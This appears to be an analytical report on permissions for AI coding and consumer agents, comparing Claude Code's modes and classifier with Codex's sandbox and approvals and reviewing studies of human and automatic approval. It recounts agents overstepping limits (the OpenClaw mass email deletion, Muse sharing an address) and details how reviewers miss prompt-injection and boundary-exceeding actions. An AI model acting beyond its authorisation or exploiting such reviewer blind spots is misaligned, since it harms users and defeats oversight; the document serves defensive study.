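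Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review should consider the authority an agent could gain through other agents it can influence. In this theory, one agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Reviewers look for any agent with too wide a reach, influence that nobody authorised, and dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its access.

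To decide which connections matter, Parisel places all the organisation's resources in a tree and calculates a distance between any two actions:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering meet at depth 1, which gives 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of Finance meet at depth 2, which gives 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The organisation sets a threshold and ignores any connection between agents that falls below it.

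The example uses a threshold of 0.21875. If the two payment agents had all their permissions in Finance, the largest possible distance would be 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, so the review would miss them. Yet preparing and releasing the same payment is one of the oldest combinations that companies try to keep apart. A lower threshold would catch the pair but would also flag many more harmless connections. Parisel presents no experiment, so it's unclear how many warnings a real company would get. The argument for reviewing permissions together is sound even if this distance isn't the best way to do it.

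### Safeguards before an agent gets credentials

Someone with authority over the account should approve each credential before the agent can use it. Installing or starting the agent shouldn't count as approval. The request should show which service the credential works with, what it allows, when it expires and whose authority the agent will use. It should also show what the agent can already access, because the risk of granting email access depends on whether the agent can also read payroll.

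By default, the agent should have its own identity, work with test data and browse while logged out. New credentials should allow only what the task needs and expire when it ends. The narrowest token should be the easiest to create, and an account-wide token should take extra effort. PocketOS had the opposite experience with Railway. Because predictions of a task's needs will sometimes be wrong, the agent also needs a quick way to ask for one more permission.

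Approval can't control credentials that nobody meant to grant. Long-lived keys should stay out of any file the agent can open, and a separate program can hold them and make approved requests for the agent. Railway now offers a connection of roughly this kind, in which the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share, and leaves no token on disk. This would remove the kind of stored token that Cursor found, but an agent can still misuse any tool that can change something. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

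The service that receives the credential should protect against irreversible actions too, with a delay or a separate approval that the agent can't give. The building firm could let its assistant read invoices and draft payments to suppliers already on file, while the manager releases each payment from their own bank login. A thief who copied the assistant's key could then see the firm's invoices and fill the bank's queue with false drafts, but couldn't send any money.

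## Executing: how products grade what a running agent may do

Products let some of an executing agent's tool calls run immediately, hold others for approval and make the rest fail. Coding agents have the most finely graded settings. Claude Code has a list of permission modes, while Codex has one setting for what the agent can reach and another for when it must ask for approval.

### Claude Code's six modes

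Anthropic's guide to permission modes described these six in late November 2026:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder and run commands that only read | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Read, explore and write a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
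| Auto | Read, edit files in the working folder, and do whatever a second model approves | Claude Code blocks them and tells Claude why |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | A few actions still need approval or fail |

A user can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. Approving a plan also changes the mode, and one of the choices is "Yes, and use auto mode", so a user who is judging the plan also decides how closely to supervise the work. The shortcut normally exits plan mode, but pressing it while the approval question is open approves the plan, which makes it easier to make both decisions by accident.

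Bypass mode has the strictest entry conditions. The user has to make it available when starting the session and accept responsibility for what Claude does without checks, in a warning that later sessions skip once it has been accepted. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access.

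The modes look like a scale from cautious to permissive, but only some of them fit on one. If *A*(*m*) is the set of actions that run in mode *m* without a question to the user, then:

*A*(Manual) ⊆ *A*(Accept edits) ⊆ *A*(Bypass)

Auto mode doesn't have a fixed place in this order, because it gives Claude more freedom than accept-edits mode with most commands but less when deleting old files from the working folder. In accept-edits mode, Claude can delete these files without review. In auto mode, the second model reviews the command and by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

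### Rules, protected files and actions that no mode approves

Users and administrators can also write rules for particular tools and commands. Anthropic's permissions guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code lists the order in which it checks a tool call:

1. Hooks, the developer's own commands, can refuse the call.
2. A deny rule can refuse it.
3. An ask rule can require confirmation.
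4. The permission mode can approve it.
5. An allow rule can approve it.
6. A function supplied by the developer decides any call that is left, for example by asking a person.

Deny rules are checked before the mode, so they work even in bypass mode. Allow rules are checked after it, so they can't restrict what the mode has already approved. A developer who puts only "Read" in the `allowed_tools` setting and then selects bypass mode gets an agent that can also write files and run commands, even though the setting's name implies that only listed tools are allowed. To keep an agent close to a fixed list of tools, the developer has to combine the list with don't-ask mode.

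Claude Code gives extra protection to files that could change what it or other programs do later. These *protected paths* include its own settings, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. An allow rule in a settings file can't pre-approve writes to them. Manual and accept-edits modes prompt the user, and auto mode normally sends the write to the second model. This only partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, because bypass mode allows these writes.

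A few actions need a decision in every mode, including calls to connectors that an organisation has set to require approval and commands that would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code refuses such a deletion if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes. The check looks for the two standard Unix deletion commands, so it can miss a program that deletes the same files another way. In bypass mode, users can turn the prompt off with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

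### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes over most of the user's reviewing. By default it is Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then lets Claude read files and edit unprotected ones in the working folder. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for another way to do the task, and after repeated blocks Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier gives no answer, the action doesn't run.

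Some allow rules are broad enough to make this review pointless. A rule that permits any Python command, for example, lets Claude run any program it can write in Python. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves that mode.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading a script and running it immediately, sending sensitive data outside the project, changing a live system, and starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox. It allows Claude to fetch web pages, install packages that the project already lists, and push code to the project's own repository. When Claude delegates work to another agent, the classifier reviews the assignment, the agent's actions and its final report.

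The classifier also takes account of what the user has said. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. A permission has to be more specific than a restriction. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because a force push can overwrite other people's work and the user has to name the branch. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, since the action stays blocked when the permission is vague.

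When Claude Code calls the classifier itself, it sends the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of Claude's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. An attacker's text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier also can't check what Claude has just read, so it may have less information about the situation than a person watching the screen. A separate check scans the tool results for prompt injection before Claude reads them.

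### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments because the classifier might allow some risky actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic based the change partly on a test in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. On 22 October, it added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

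By late November, Claude Code also started in auto mode by default on business plans and through other cloud providers. But organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law started in Manual, as did unattended automated runs. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve it.

The August change moved many users to a more permissive mode that they hadn't chosen. Claude Code showed them a notice the first time, and users who had set another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. The Firefox figures suggest that the large majority would never have touched the setting. Under a strict entry condition, Anthropic would have asked them too.

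### Codex's two settings

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and who has to approve it, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the sandbox mode and the approval policy. The three sandbox modes are read-only, workspace-write and full access. The main approval policies are *on-request*, where Codex asks before leaving the sandbox, and *never*, where it doesn't ask.

| | On-request | Never |
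|---|---|---|
| **Read-only** | Codex reads files, and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network | Codex can only read |
| **Workspace-write** | Codex edits and runs commands in the project, and asks before going further | The same limits, with no way to go further |
| **Full access** | No boundary to cross, so few questions | No limits and no questions |

If *B* is the set of actions that the sandbox permits, the basic rule for an action *a* is:

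- *a* ∈ *B*: the action runs.
- *a* ∉ *B* and the policy is on-request: a reviewer decides.
- *a* ∉ *B* and the policy is never: the action fails.

As an exception, Codex always requires approval to call a connected app's tool if the app's developer has labelled it as destructive. This safeguard depends on developers labelling their tools honestly, so it helps less with a tool server that a stranger wrote.

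Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request approvals for a folder under version control, where edits are easier to undo, and read-only for other folders. In both cases commands have no network access by default. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new instructions to the agent. Even in workspace-write, Codex can't change its own settings folder or the project's Git history.

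The operating system enforces these limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to programs that Codex starts, such as package managers, so a command can't escape the limits by launching another program. However, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that until version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to some paths they couldn't evaluate, which they now block.

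Codex's cloud version tightens its limits partway through a task. During setup, the task can use the network and any secrets the user has provided, for instance to install packages. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This is similar to how tcpdump gives up authority under Capsicum.

### Automatic review in Codex

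Under the on-request policy, the user is the reviewer by default but can choose a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the second agent decides only whether a particular action may go outside it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI added this option. Frequent questions led some users to switch to full access, where nothing enforces a limit. Others wrote rules that were far too broad, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python". One user's settings always allowed the command that starts a new copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, so the restricted agent could launch an unrestricted one.

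In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

These figures show how often the system interrupts people, but they are little evidence of whether the 713 approvals were right. The reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or make a request that looks harmless.

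Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands, including many that affect only the project, whereas Codex lets a command run unreviewed if it stays within the sandbox. Codex's reviewer can also read the results of earlier tool calls and look up missing facts. This gives it more information than Claude Code's classifier, which receives no tool results, but can also expose it to an attacker's text.

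### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the settings it uses for Codex internally. Staff can't override the main ones. They can choose the read-only or workspace-write sandbox, but not full access. Codex can connect to a list of expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't connect to the text-sharing site Pastebin. Automatic review handles requests to leave the sandbox, though a few read-only commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, can run outside it without approval.

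Codex stores its login in the operating system's protected credential store, and its logs record users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. After a security alert, another AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user asked for and sends its analysis to the security team.

The published configuration also makes everything in an engineer's `~/development` folder writable. If an engineer keeps all their projects there, an agent working on one has permission to change the others. This avoids many approval requests but grants more access than least privilege would allow.

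### Installing one package

Suppose a developer working on the building firm's invoice upload form asks the agent to add a calendar for choosing dates. The agent tries to run `npm install` to download a calendar package the project doesn't yet use.

| Product and setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual or accept edits | Claude Code asks the developer |
| Claude Code, plan | The classifier reviews the command, or Claude Code asks if auto mode is unavailable |
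| Claude Code, auto | The classifier decides |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Claude Code refuses, unless a rule already allows the command |
| Claude Code, bypass | The installation runs |
| Codex, read-only or workspace-write, on-request | The developer or the reviewing agent decides |
| Codex, read-only or workspace-write, never | The installation fails |
| Codex, workspace-write with the network turned on | The installation runs inside the sandbox |
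| Codex, full access | The installation runs with no sandbox |

The result in auto mode is the hardest to predict. By default, the classifier allows packages that the project already lists, but this one is new. The developer asked for a calendar without naming a package, so the result depends on whether the classifier treats the installation as part of the request. If the developer had mentioned that the firm keeps its own store of approved packages, the classifier would by default block an attempt to bypass that store.

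The package's access to the machine matters as much as who approved it. As the Cline incident showed, an npm package can run a script during installation. In Claude Code's bypass mode, without isolation, that script runs with the developer's full permissions. The same happens in Codex if somebody approves running the command outside the sandbox, so after a careless approval Codex offers about the same protection as Claude Code in bypass mode.

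If Codex instead runs the installation inside the workspace-write sandbox with the network on, the script can't write files elsewhere on the machine. But *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* lists this sandbox as able to read anywhere, so a malicious script could still find a key in another folder and send it over the network. Codex lets users block reads of particular files, which would protect any key whose file they remembered to block.

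### One list or two settings

A single list of modes is easier to use because the developer makes one choice, and Claude Code shows the current mode at the bottom of the screen. But the mode doesn't determine what a command can reach once it runs. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works independently of auto mode, so two people in auto mode may face very different risks from the same mistake.

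In Codex, the effect of the approval policy depends on the sandbox setting. "Never ask" is the strictest policy in a read-only sandbox and the most permissive one with full access. Claude Code avoids this ambiguity by giving the two situations different names, "don't ask" and "bypass".

A change to one setting can also remove a protection that depended on the other. Until August 2026, Codex had a third policy called `untrusted`, which ran known-safe commands automatically and asked for approval before running any others. Crosley (2026) tested the version that removed it in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. Codex refused to start if its settings still contained the old value, which is safer than silently choosing another policy. The recommended replacement was `on-request`. But anyone who had combined `untrusted` with full access to get a powerful agent that asked each time would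 lose most of those approval prompts, because full access has no sandbox boundary to trigger them.

When one name covers several settings, it can be unclear what those settings are. OpenAI defined its `--full-auto` option as workspace-write with on-request approvals, while *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* describes the same option as having no approval prompts. OpenAI has been removing the option, so scripts will have to specify each setting separately.

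The two designs are nonetheless becoming more alike. OpenAI's newer documentation describes three modes, "Ask for approval", "Auto-review" and "Full access", each of which sets a sandbox, an approval policy and a reviewer. This seems a sensible compromise, because most users can choose from a short list while administrators can still see the underlying settings. A record that lists an agent as "executing" would also need to state its sandbox, approval policy and reviewer.

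### Instructions and enforced limits

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when Yue connected it to the main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

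Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected the size of the inbox had caused the problem. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent compresses the earlier part of the conversation, a process called context compaction. The compressed version may leave out an instruction. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The account rests on Yue's own posts, and the AI Incident Database describes the event more cautiously, as a reported attempt to delete the emails.

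Whatever the exact cause, the instruction was the safeguard that failed. The agent's mailbox access let it delete messages from the start, just as Replit's agent could delete a database during Lemkin's code freeze. If Yue had given the agent read-only access, forgetting the instruction would only have led to some failed requests. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one, because the test never tried the instruction under conditions as demanding.

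Auto mode has a milder version of this weakness. Its classifier rereads the conversation before each decision to find instructions such as "don't push". Claude Code doesn't store these instructions as rules, so they can be lost when the conversation is compacted. Anthropic warns users about this and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

Even a deny rule may not block every action it forbids. In Anthropic's example, a rule forbids writing to a folder called `/secrets`. Claude Code applies the rule to its own file tools and to common shell commands, but a script that opens the files itself can still write there. Stopping the script requires a restriction enforced by the operating system.

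| Safeguard | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait until I tell you" | The agent itself | The agent forgets or ignores it |
| Automatic review | A second model | The second model misjudges the action |
| Deny rule | The software that runs the agent | A script does the same thing in a form the rule doesn't match |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Someone makes it too wide or turns it off |

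A product can have the second safeguard without the fourth. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an auto mode for the company's coding agent, whose command-line and desktop versions don't sandbox code on the user's machine. It warns that auto mode "isn't a security boundary", because its classifier can make mistakes.

### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Consumer agents usually have fewer settings than coding agents, and they may work while their users aren't watching. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's "dots", both released in September 2026, run on the companies' cloud computers and can act when the user is away.

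In late September, the Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he had never spoken to was outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips (2026) writes in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report, that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge.

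Robb later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Muse may therefore have stayed within its permission, but one answer had covered several very different actions. Sharing an address can't be undone, while a seller can correct a mistake in a listing and usually back out of a sale.

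Codex's treatment of tools labelled destructive suggests one remedy. Muse could let "always allow" cover routine replies but still ask before it reveals an address or agrees to a meeting. It would then ask one or two questions per sale, and Robb would have known that someone was coming.

Muse wouldn't have needed to ask a question to avoid its other mistake. It suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for a second item, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Marketplace could easily enforce a minimum price by storing the number and rejecting any lower offer that Muse tried to make or accept, although it would be harder to stop Muse from hinting at a lower price in a message.

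## Does approval at the moment of action work?

Most agent products ask a person to approve risky actions as they come up. A second model can handle many of these approvals, and a sandbox can make many of them unnecessary. These safeguards fail in different ways, which affects where human decisions should fall among the readiness states.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many similar ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

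Users' settings are better evidence that approval prompts wear people down. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where almost nothing needs approval.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%) than those who weren't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people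 had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests a reason. Someone who delegates a task stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?"

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

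The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six of these commands even early on. Cutting the number of prompts therefore wouldn't make this kind of review reliable.

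The testers didn't own the code and had nothing to lose, but the survey gives little reason to think that a developer working on a live database would check more carefully. Developers of safety-critical systems told Wu and colleagues that they approved six of the seven types of action without close review *more* often than other developers did.

People did better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the prompt showed.

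| Experiment | Reviewers | Unwanted actions among those reviewed | Share the reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

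In the smaller experiments, reviewing was the participants' whole job, and they should have refused a large share of the requests. In everyday coding, dangerous commands are rare and the developer wants to do something else, so Anthropic's result is probably closer to normal use.

### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt that describes only the next action can omit the reason to refuse it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the prompt doesn't mention where the contents came from.

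With a conventional approval prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of harmful requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when it also connected those steps to explain what the action would do. The last drop could be due to chance, but the added information clearly reduced approvals of harmful requests overall.

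Reviewers also took longer with the most informative prompt, a median of 33 seconds per decision compared with 16 for the conventional one, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes. Few developers would accept that delay for every command, but it is short enough for three or four decisions about what an agent may access.

Software can gather some of this evidence before anyone decides. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and gives an automatic reviewer a report of the effects. In one case, a user asked for a database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The sandbox run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The sandbox added about half a second to each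 command that the reviewer allowed.

### What automatic reviewers miss

A separate reviewer is useful partly because a model can recognise a harmful step and take it anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and also asked each model, given the same view, whether to stop. The agents still went ahead in 16% to 68% of the harmful tasks where the model said to stop, depending on the model and its settings.

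These reviewers' performance depends heavily on the test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and its classifier missed 17% of them. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history. Anthropic said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

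Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Since Anthropic had worked on some of those attacks, 7% may understate how often the classifier misses new ones. The unseen set is better evidence that the changes helped. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

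OpenAI's figures for Codex look similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that the agent rarely blocks what users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety because users approve almost everything.

Independent researchers got much worse results with ambiguous tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but its limits were not (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all actions that changed something were direct edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on three products, counting only actions that reached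 a reviewer (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Test | Product | Harmful or forbidden actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | Claude Code | 17% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | Claude Code | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after the fixes | Claude Code | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic cases | Codex | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 81% |
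| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Codex | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) |

Of the 143 forbidden actions in the November test, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, so the high figures don't mean that these reviewers usually let dangerous commands through. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. No reviewer had the information needed to apply the rule, though a cautious one might have requested it. Using a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to finish its reviews and the product treats a refusal as a block.

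### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag those six in each mode, along with 89 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto sessions, the rates are 6/95 = 6.3% for manual and 6/250 = 2.4% for auto, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing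 harm, but it can't establish that auto mode does so.

### Prompt injection tests

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks on its own agent and OpenAI's, ten times each per model.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average (bypass mode) |
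| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% (full access) |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack in bypass mode, which is good evidence of their own resistance. But this left auto mode with almost nothing to stop, so the test is weak evidence about its classifier. The measured benefit was larger in Codex, where Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, although more attacks still succeeded there than in Claude's auto mode.

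The true success rate could also be above zero even though every attempt failed. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, that limit is 0.42%. But ten tries at the same attack aren't independent, and counting each attack once gives 3/72, or 4.2%. A sensible upper limit is between the two, and it applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

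Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, although some of the choices favoured OpenAI. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models did not. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

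OpenAI's own tests suggest that its models have become better at resisting prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one attack technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The November study by Yang and colleagues tested each product on 244 injection cases, none of which led an agent to propose a forbidden action. But those cases came from a 2024 benchmark, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents.

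The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a later attack by an outside researcher in which auto mode let a malicious program start and then blocked the command meant to stop it. When Anthropic announced the new default, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval but asked for more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, so a reviewer has little reason to block it.

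### Sandboxes

A sandbox could limit the damage from Willison's package even if nobody recognised the attack, provided the agent couldn't reach valuable keys and could connect only to expected sites. Its protection doesn't depend on anyone staying alert or correctly interpreting what the user wants. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed in the four agents they tested, but concluded that established operating-system techniques, including this kind of isolation, could reduce many of the weaknesses. Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval requests, as OpenAI's internal figures for Codex showed.

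Sandboxes take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs configuring, and that giving an agent access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

A sandbox also can't check the purpose of an action it permits. If the bookkeeping assistant is allowed to email the auditor, the sandbox can't distinguish an email of summary totals from one of raw invoice rows. A sandbox works well for the credentialed state because it limits what the agent can reach, but a person or another system has to judge how the agent uses that access.

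### Fewer and larger decisions

If people review small, frequent requests badly, it seems sensible to ask them fewer, larger questions, such as whether an agent should have access to the bank. Anthropic's figures appear to support this, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A rejection isn't necessarily a safety decision, though. Let *b* be the share of plans that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous plans that users reject, and *t* the share of safe plans that they reject for other reasons. The overall rejection rate is:

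*r* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *t*

If 1% of plans are dangerous and users reject 39% of all plans, they reject 38.4% of safe plans when they catch every dangerous one and 39.4% when they catch none. We therefore can't tell from the 39% rejection rate whether users notice danger, only that they have opinions about plans.

Taste and misunderstandings probably account for many of the rejections. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that products distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach.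 People who reject a plan may often be rejecting the whole approach. Anthropic could test plan review by hiding a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with the permission prompts, and counting how many people catch it.

Yan's experiment provides more direct evidence against the idea. Another group of 35 participants set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, about 20 percentage points fewer, after statistical adjustment, than the group asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan assigned some of these participants to the group without randomising, and 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to affect the comparison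 group's decisions. Still, the experiment shows that setting rules in advance doesn't protect people who mostly choose "ask".

People had difficulty giving a firm answer about a whole category of actions. For example, "Never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from booking an airport ride that the task required. A question about one job is easier to answer because the person can name the accounts, folders or suppliers involved.

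Yang and colleagues found that this kind of detail makes a large difference. They added a sentence to each ambiguous request stating what the agent could change, for example only one person's files in one test environment. Their three reviewers then judged the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
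| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with it, none proposed a forbidden action. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so a busy manager's version would leave more gaps. A clear limit also still needs enforcement. In one run, Codex's reviewer judged 30 medium-risk actions to be poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because the possible harm seemed small or reversible.

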